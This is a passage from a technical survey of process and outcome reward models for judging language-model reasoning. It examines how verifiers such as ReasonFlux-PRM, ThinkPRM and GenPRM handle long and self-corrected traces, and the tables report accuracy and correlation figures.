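So the expected squared error grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.1 and no errors cancel, so that $\gamma$ is 0. At 8 steps the typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) is at least 0.28, which puts the PRM's score off by a factor of about 1.3. At 100 steps it is at least 1, which is a factor of about 2.7. A generative PRM adds variance at each step because it samples the text of its checks, so its lower bound rises faster.

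The upper limit proved for ORMs does not depend on length. But the proof assumes that the variance of an ORM's error stays below a constant however long the solution is, which is most of what needs to be proved. Experiments are needed to find out whether a verifier can judge 100 steps as accurately as 8. The critics on DeltaBench read whole traces and gave no step scores to combine, but they still got worse as the traces got longer.

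The theorem about PRMs also fits self-corrected traces badly. Its proof assumes that if the final step is correct, every earlier step was correct too, which is false by definition for a self-corrected trace. The theorem concerns the product of the step scores, while the experiments used the minimum. It therefore describes how errors build up on long solutions without repairs, and it generalizes the false-alarm arithmetic for those solutions.

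To test this, the researchers sorted solutions from the 14 fields into eight groups by number of steps: 1–2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7–8, 9–13 and 14–162. As solutions got longer, the PRMs became much worse than the ORMs at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers then calculated the correlation between the average number of steps in each field and how far each verifier beat majority voting there:

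| Verifier | Correlation between solution length and lead over voting |
|---|---|
| PRM classifier | −0.058 |
| Generative PRM | −0.608 |
| ORM classifier | 0.316 |
| Generative ORM | 0.399 |

The correlation for the PRM classifier, the standard kind of PRM, is practically zero. With 14 fields, a correlation must be at least about 0.53 in magnitude to be significant at the 5% level, and only the generative PRM's is. Length thus seems to hurt a generative PRM's choice of answers, but the evidence that it hurts a standard PRM's is weak.

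The comparison by field can't isolate the effect of length either, because models write more on questions they find hard. Majority voting, which uses no verifier, also became much less accurate on longer solutions.

### Why the generative PRM did worst

Lee and colleagues attribute the generative PRM's weakness partly to consensus filtering. To survive the filter, a check of a whole solution has to match one label, but a step-by-step check has to match every label up to the first error. A longer solution is more likely to have a verdict that doesn't match its label, so the filter discards mostly long solutions. In the 14 fields, filtering left 171,780 training checks for the generative ORM and 94,156 for the generative PRM.

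The effect was measured with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average change in length that would turn one set of solution lengths into another. The distance from the test solutions was 0.202 for the unfiltered training data, 0.532 for the generative ORM's data and 3.083 for the generative PRM's. In fields where the distance was larger, the generative PRM's lead over majority voting tended to be smaller (correlation −0.625). The correlations for the other three verifiers were weak.

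Relabeling the steps with Gemini 2.0 Flash and loosening the filter let more solutions through, but neither brought solution lengths much closer to those in the test set or improved the results. The length gap and the poor results may therefore share a cause, such as unreliable labels in some fields.

A PRM trained only on short solutions could do badly on long ones even if long text were not inherently hard to score. This would be a length mismatch between training and test data, similar to the mismatch between polished solutions and reasoning traces.

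### Noisy labels on long solutions

The second explanation for the generative PRM's poor results in the 14 fields is that automatic step labels contain many mistakes. Lee and colleagues simulated such mistakes in mathematics by randomly flipping step labels in PRM800K. They varied both the chance of flipping each label and the share of solutions affected, then tested the retrained verifiers on grade-school problems. As the noise increased, the PRM classifier's F1 dropped sharply, while the generative PRM's fell much less. Label noise therefore can't be the whole reason for the generative PRM's poor results.

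As with false alarms, a longer trace is more likely to contain at least one label error. If an automatic labeler wrongly marks 2% of correct steps as errors, and its mistakes are independent, a false error will appear in 15% of error-free solutions with 8 steps and 87% of those with 100 steps. Under first-error labeling, the loss excludes everything after the false error, so a long trace may contribute only its opening steps and one wrong label. A PRM trained on such data would get few examples of correct steps from late in a trace.

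### Short solutions with the same failure

Lee and colleagues also present solutions that recover from an error as part of their argument that length is the problem, since recoveries make solutions longer and longer solutions offer more chances to recover. But their test used the 15.3% of ProcessBench solutions that contain an error and still reach the right answer, and ProcessBench solutions average only five to nine steps. PRMs did much worse than ORMs on this subset, so the failure does not require a long trace.

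Increasing the base model from 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters improved the ORMs on these solutions and made the PRMs worse. The researchers suggest that larger PRMs more thoroughly learn the assumption in their training data that no step after an error is correct. The minimum rule is a simpler explanation. Under this rule, a PRM that finds the error has to reject the solution, and a larger PRM probably finds more errors. The generative PRM stops checking at the first wrong step, so it never reaches a repair.

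To check whether the ORMs did well just by recognizing the right answer, the researchers replaced all the steps before the last with steps from other solutions. The ORMs' scores dropped sharply, and more for the larger models, so the ORMs do take the reasoning into account.

How far these results apply to reasoning models is uncertain. Most of the solutions in the study came from ordinary instruction-tuned models, and only one of the eight length groups contained solutions of more than 13 steps. In an earlier version of the paper, Lee and colleagues report limiting sequences to 750 tokens in mathematics and 650 in the other fields. Both limits are shorter than two average steps in the traces of Yang and colleagues.

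They also found that scoring a solution by its minimum, mean, product or last step score gave almost the same results, with the minimum slightly ahead. If accumulated low scores were the main reason for the PRMs' weakness, switching to the last score should have helped. But on solutions this short, the rules have little chance to produce different results.

### Early scores and late scores

The reliability of a PRM's scores may also depend on a step's position in the solution. Cinquin and colleagues found early scores less predictive than late ones. For the Qwen scorer, the correlation between step scores and a right answer was about 0.5 near the final step and about 0.37 ten steps earlier.

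In the paper's data, the least predictive scores are those furthest from the end, although its phrase "degrades with reasoning depth" sounds as if late steps were the problem. If reading a long context made the PRM less accurate, the scores near the end should have been the worst. However, this is not a clean test, because the outcome is easier to predict from late steps. An early step can be valid in a solution that later goes wrong, so even a perfect judge of steps would predict the outcome poorly from the opening lines. In the six-step example, steps 1 and 2 deserve the same high scores whether the solution ends with 35 or 40.

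The same study compared six ways of combining the scores. The table gives the accuracy when each rule chose among eight solutions, and the average correlation between the combined score and whether the answer was right.

| Rule | Accuracy | Correlation with a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Last score | 72.7% | 0.557 |
| Minimum | 72.2% | 0.575 |
| Mean | 72.1% | 0.550 |
| Product | 72.0% | 0.533 |
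| Maximum | 68.8% | 0.209 |
| Sum | 67.6% | 0.024 |

The first four rules did not differ significantly in accuracy. The sum gives higher scores to solutions with more steps, and its correlation with a right answer was almost zero. So solution length can ruin a selection rule, but the choice among the rules developers normally use made little difference on solutions that averaged 9.7 steps.

On longer solutions, the scores became less informative for most of the trace. The PRM predicted the outcome better on grade-school and competition mathematics, which it was trained on, than on other problems. This gap closed about 30 steps from the end, because the scores correlated weakly with the outcome for both groups. A reasoning model's trace can have more than 100 steps when researchers split it at blank lines, and most of those steps are more than 30 steps from the end. If the pattern carries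 over, guided search on such traces would base most of its choices on scores that are poor predictors of the outcome.

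## Do retrained or reasoning verifiers judge repaired traces better?

Developers have tried to overcome the weaknesses of standard PRMs by training a scorer on reasoning models' own thinking, or by having a reasoning model write out a check of the steps before it gives a verdict. Both kinds of verifier beat most older PRMs on their developers' tests, but a verifier can score well on those tests without being able to tell a true repair from a fake one.

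Retraining needs labels, and rollout labeling, the cheapest way to get them, fails when a reasoning model completes the solutions. *Athena* (2025), a study of PRMs for multimodal problems, tested rollout labeling with a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 as the completer. More than 98% of the steps were labeled correct, because the model usually reached the right answer even from a wrong step. A PRM could match nearly all of these labels by always answering "correct", so it could learn very little about errors from them.

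### Rewards for resembling the final response

Zou and colleagues avoided rollouts from individual steps when they built ReasonFlux-PRM, a scorer for thinking text. They fine-tuned Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on DeepSeek-R1 outputs, each with a long stretch of thinking and a polished final response. (They give the number of training examples as 10,000 in one place and 1,000 in another.) The training target for each thinking step combines three scores:

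- Alignment measures how closely the step resembles the final response. An encoder turns each text into a list of numbers, and the score is the cosine similarity of the two lists.
- Quality is GPT-4o's judgment of whether the step is sound, given the problem, the earlier steps and the final response.
- Coherence measures whether the step resembles the one before it more than it resembles steps from unrelated traces.

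The target is a weighted average that favors whichever scores are highest:

$$r_t = \sum_{k} w_k\, r_t^{k}, \qquad w_k = \frac{e^{r_t^{k}}}{\sum_j e^{r_t^{j}}}$$

where $k$ runs over the three scores. Here is what the formula gives for three steps, using made-up but plausible component scores. The first two steps come from the example about numbers divisible by neither 4 nor 6. In the third, the model starts listing the numbers one by one, makes no mistake, and gives up because the list is too long.

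| Step | Alignment | Quality | Coherence | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 5, the repair | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| Step 3, the double count | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| A valid approach the model abandons | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.62 |

The repair scores well on alignment because the final response also has to mention the overlap between the two groups. The double count gets the same alignment score, since "25 numbers are divisible by at least one" is almost the same sentence as "20 numbers are divisible by at least one", and an encoder mostly picks up the topic. The abandoned approach scores low because nothing in the final response resembles it. Alignment therefore rewards a repair for its subject matter rather than for the correction, and it penalizes exploration that the final response leaves out. Zou and colleagues anticipated the penalty on exploration and added the quality score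 to offset it, but in this example the offset only raises the valid exploration to the same score as the error.

Alignment also uses the final response as the standard, even when that response is wrong. In a fake correction that ends with 60 − 25 = 35, the response matches the double count and contradicts the repair. The quality score would then have to outweigh the alignment score.

The second part of the training target covers the whole output. GPT-4o reduces the output to a short outline of its strategy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model tries to solve the problem five times by following the outline, and the reward is the share of attempts that succeed. This part should score repaired traces fairly. The outline for the six-step example would probably be to count both groups, subtract the overlap and subtract the result from 60, the same as for a solution without the error. However, a sound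 strategy for a hard problem could score zero because the small model can't carry it out. Rollout labels have the same weakness.

Unlike a standard PRM, ReasonFlux-PRM also has a training objective that includes the final response in the scorer's input for each thinking step. This matters for repairs because it gives the scorer some evidence of how the reasoning turned out. The final response is available when choosing among finished outputs, but not during guided search.

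### What the reported gains measure

Zou and colleagues report average gains of 12.1% in fine-tuning, 4.5% in reinforcement learning and 6.3% in best-of-N selection. All three are gains in how well another model answers questions when ReasonFlux-PRM selects its training data, rewards it or chooses among its answers.

The fine-tuning test repeated the earlier experiment, in which each PRM chose 1,000 outputs for training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model trained on ReasonFlux-PRM's choices got 535 of 743 questions right, compared with 491 for examples chosen by people and 477 for those the 72-billion-parameter Qwen scorer chose by rating the thinking. Averaged over the four tests, its lead was 4.7 points over the human choice and 11.6 points over the 7-billion-parameter Qwen scorer, so the 12.1% probably refers to a comparison with older PRMs.

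The comparison may be unfair because the paper describes the pool of candidate outputs in two ways, once as 59,000 Gemini outputs and once as the DeepSeek-R1 collection that ReasonFlux-PRM was trained on. If ReasonFlux-PRM chose from the second pool and the other PRMs chose from the first, some of its lead may come from having better candidates.

One of the models trained with reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, writes long traces. The table gives its accuracy after training with three kinds of reward.

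| Reward | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 50.2 | 38.3 | 89.6 | 47.1 |
| Final answer and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 51.2 | 40.8 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Final answer and ReasonFlux-PRM-7B | 54.6 | 44.2 | 94.8 | 51.6 |

ReasonFlux-PRM adds 5.0 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the standard Qwen scorer. It ranks higher on all four tests, which makes the result more convincing, although a second run of the ReasonFlux setup scored 93.8 on MATH500, a point lower. Training on thinking text probably produces a more useful reward for a reasoning model, but a standard PRM was already somewhat useful.

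None of this tests whether ReasonFlux-PRM accepts repairs. The paper's two worked examples come closest, but neither contains an error that the model later corrects. In one, the model makes an error and never fixes it, and the step scores fall from above 0.9 to below 0.3 and stay there. In the other, the model reaches the right answer and then writes "Let's double check the calculations". The scorer gives the rechecking steps between 0.92 and 0.99, so it doesn't seem to penalize rechecking in itself.

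### Predicting success as well as correctness

A more modest change is to keep the classifier and add a second output. Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, trained a model called BiRM to estimate both whether each step is correct and whether the solution will end with the right answer. The score for a partial solution is

$$f(s_t) = g(s_t) + \beta\, h(s_t)$$

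where $g$ combines the step scores so far, $h$ is the estimated chance of success, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them.

For a repaired trace, the second term can rise again after an error even if the first can't. The step scores of the repaired trace and of the wrong solution that stops at 35 had products of 0.045 and 0.056. If $h$ is 0.95 for the repaired trace and 0.05 for the wrong solution, and $\beta$ is 1, their totals are about 1.0 and 0.1. But a wrong solution whose error the scorer missed could have a $g$ of 0.85 and an $h$ of 0.3, giving it a higher total than the repaired trace, at 1.15.

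BiRM's second output helped on short solutions. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, BiRM chose correct answers 68.3% of the time on average, compared with 66.3% for an ordinary PRM and 63.6% for majority voting. Chen and colleagues tested it on grade-school, competition and Chinese college-entrance problems, using solutions from fine-tuned base models rather than reasoning models.

### Verifiers that write out their checks

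A generative verifier has more opportunity to recognize a repair than a classifier does, because it can write "step 5 replaces the 25 from step 3, and the new figure is right" before it gives a score. Whether it does so depends on its instructions and training examples, and the two best-known designs both kept the convention of stopping at the first error.

Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, built their verifier, ThinkPRM, in three stages:

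1. They asked the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview to check solutions from PRM800K step by step, marking each step correct or incorrect.
2. They kept 1,000 checks in which every verdict matched the human label, discarding any longer than 4,096 tokens.
3. They fine-tuned reasoning models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters on those checks.

At test time, ThinkPRM writes its check and then answers the question "Is the solution correct?" The probabilities of "yes" and "no" give the score, as in the generative verifiers of Lee and colleagues. ThinkPRM used about 8,000 labels and outperformed a classifier built on the same 14-billion-parameter model and trained on all 712,000.

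The first-stage prompt instructed QwQ to stop at the first incorrect step, because the remaining steps didn't need checking. The second-stage filter could not have rewarded checking further, since PRM800K has no labels after the first error. In the six-step example, a verifier that learned this behavior would accept steps 1 and 2, reject step 3, stop, and answer that the solution is incorrect. Such a verifier would reject repaired traces more reliably as it got better at finding errors.

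Removing the instruction to stop might not be enough. Khalifa and colleagues observed that once their verifier judges one step incorrect, it becomes more likely to judge the following steps incorrect too. They call this *step label interference* and list it as a limitation of generative PRMs, but don't measure its size. They also give an example in which a distilled R1 model with no verifier training decides that step 6 of a solution is wrong and infers that the later steps are probably wrong too. This is a single example chosen for illustration, but it shows that a reasoning model can assume the steps after an error are wrong even without training on first-error labels.

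In *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the verifier analyzes each step in words, then writes a Python program to test the step's claims. After the program runs, the verifier uses its output to judge the step, and the probability of "Yes" becomes the step's score. The program could determine whether step 3 of the example is correct by counting the numbers up to 60 that are divisible by 4 or 6, which gives 20.

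Their labels come from rollouts, but they compare the success rate after a step with the rate before it:

$$P_t = \frac{\text{success rate after step } t}{\text{success rate before step } t}$$

A step counts as correct if the ratio $P_t$ is at least 0.8. Suppose 90% of continuations succeed from step 2, 20% from step 3, 20% from step 4 and 90% from step 5. Step 3 has a ratio of 0.22 and is labelled wrong, whereas ordinary hard labelling would almost certainly mark it correct. Step 4 has a ratio of 1 and is labelled correct because it doesn't lower the success rate further. Step 5, the repair, has a ratio of 4.5 and is also labelled correct. In principle, then, this rollout method can label both the error and the repair properly.

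Two later stages work against this. If no continuation from a step succeeds, Zhao and colleagues set the success rate of every later step to zero, including any step that repairs the error. They sampled 64 continuations per step for most problems, so if each continuation had a 1% chance of repairing the error, all of them would fail about 53% of the time. They also had QwQ-32B report the earliest error in each solution, then discarded the solutions where its labels disagreed with those from the continuations, about 51% of the data. If they counted every step after the earliest error as wrong, this filter would have removed the solutions with a credited repair. The solutions came from an ordinary Qwen model that wrote numbered steps, so they probably contained few repairs.

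Writing out the checks clearly helps on short solutions. The 7-billion-parameter verifier scored 60.0 on ProcessBench when trained on the same data without written analysis or code. With both, it scored 75.2, or 80.5 when the researchers averaged eight checks. Most of the gain came from the written analysis, since a version trained on that alone reached 78.8 with eight checks.

Checking long traces this way takes many tokens. GenPRM writes about 430 tokens per step when it checks solutions to AIME problems. At that rate, one check of a 26-step AIME trace would take about 11,000 tokens, nearly as many as the trace itself contains, and eight checks would take about 90,000.

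### Reasoning models as verifiers

A reasoning model can also act as a verifier without special training. Feng, Chen and colleagues prompted several such models to find the first error in ProcessBench solutions. The table compares their results with GenPRM's. The last three columns are averages over the benchmark's four problem sets.

| Verifier | Flawed solutions: first error found | Flawless solutions passed | F1 |
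|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 78.5% | 89.7% | 83.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.1% | 88.4% | 83.5 |
| GenPRM-32B, eight checks | 78.6% | 87.6% | 82.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 71.4% | 86.7% | 78.3 |
| GPT-4o | 53.9% | 73.0% | 61.9 |

The 72-billion-parameter Qwen scorer was the best dedicated PRM in the comparison by Feng, Chen and colleagues. The reasoning models beat it mainly by finding more errors. OpenAI's o1-mini scored higher still, at 87.9.

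This skill seems to come from learning to solve problems. Feng, Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, with no step labels, and its ProcessBench score rose along with its accuracy. They also found that QwQ-32B judged 83% of solutions correctly on problems it could solve and 72% on problems it couldn't. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 82% and 69%. Models write more repairs on hard problems, so a verifier of similar ability would have to judge many repaired traces on problems it can't solve.

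ProcessBench can't show whether these models accept repairs, because its solutions are short and its labels mark only the first error. Its standard prompt for language-model judges, which Zhao and colleagues reproduce, also includes an instruction to stop analyzing once they find an error, since later paragraphs may depend on that error, so a judge that follows the prompt never evaluates a repair.

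The ranking of the models also changes on long traces. On ProcessBench, o1-mini is ahead of DeepSeek-R1, which is far ahead of GPT-4o, but on DeltaBench the order is reversed. The two benchmarks use different scoring formulas and cover different subjects, but if the models' skill carried over from short solutions to long traces, their order should have stayed roughly the same.

The wording of the prompt matters too. When Khalifa and colleagues prompted QwQ-32B-Preview for a single verdict on Olympiad-level solutions, its F1 was 50.6. Requesting the first wrong step before the verdict raised F1 to 65.4, while requesting a decision on each step, which is necessary to judge a repaired trace properly, lowered it to 40.1.

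The generative ORM, the best verifier in the 14-field test by Lee and colleagues, has an advantage on repaired traces because it judges the whole solution and can accept one that recovers from an error.

### How many errors get through on traces that backtrack

A verifier could accept every repair by accepting everything, so its rate of false acceptance matters as much as its tolerance. For the step test by Yang and colleagues, whose solutions do contain repairs, this rate follows from the precision $P$, the recall $R$ and the share of correct steps $\pi$:

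$$\text{share of wrong steps accepted} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{R\,(1-P)}{P}$$

The share of correct steps is unknown but can't exceed about 62%, so the table gives the result for two possible values.

| PRM | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted, if 50% of steps are correct | Wrong steps accepted, if 60% are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 97% | 56% | 84% |
| PRM trained on relabeled long traces | 81% | 14% | 21% |
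| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 38% | 6% | 9% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 35% | 2% | 4% |

The PRM trained on relabeled long traces rejects somewhat more correct steps than the Qwen scorer but accepts only a quarter as many wrong ones. This is an improvement in judging long traces, not just a change in strictness. However, these rates cover all kinds of wrong steps, and a fake correction is probably harder to catch than an ordinary mistake because it looks like a repair.

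Reasoning models have a similar problem judging whole solutions. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 accepted a little over a fifth of their own wrong solutions to hard contest problems.

Some verifiers from 2026 handle backtracking more directly. ARBOR is software that tracks what a puzzle trace has established. Expert reviewers agreed with 78% of its flags, but that figure doesn't measure how many errors it fails to flag. Gan and colleagues' scorer estimates the chance that each step repairs the argument. Its results include traces from two reasoning models, but they count correct final answers, not errors the scorer accepted.
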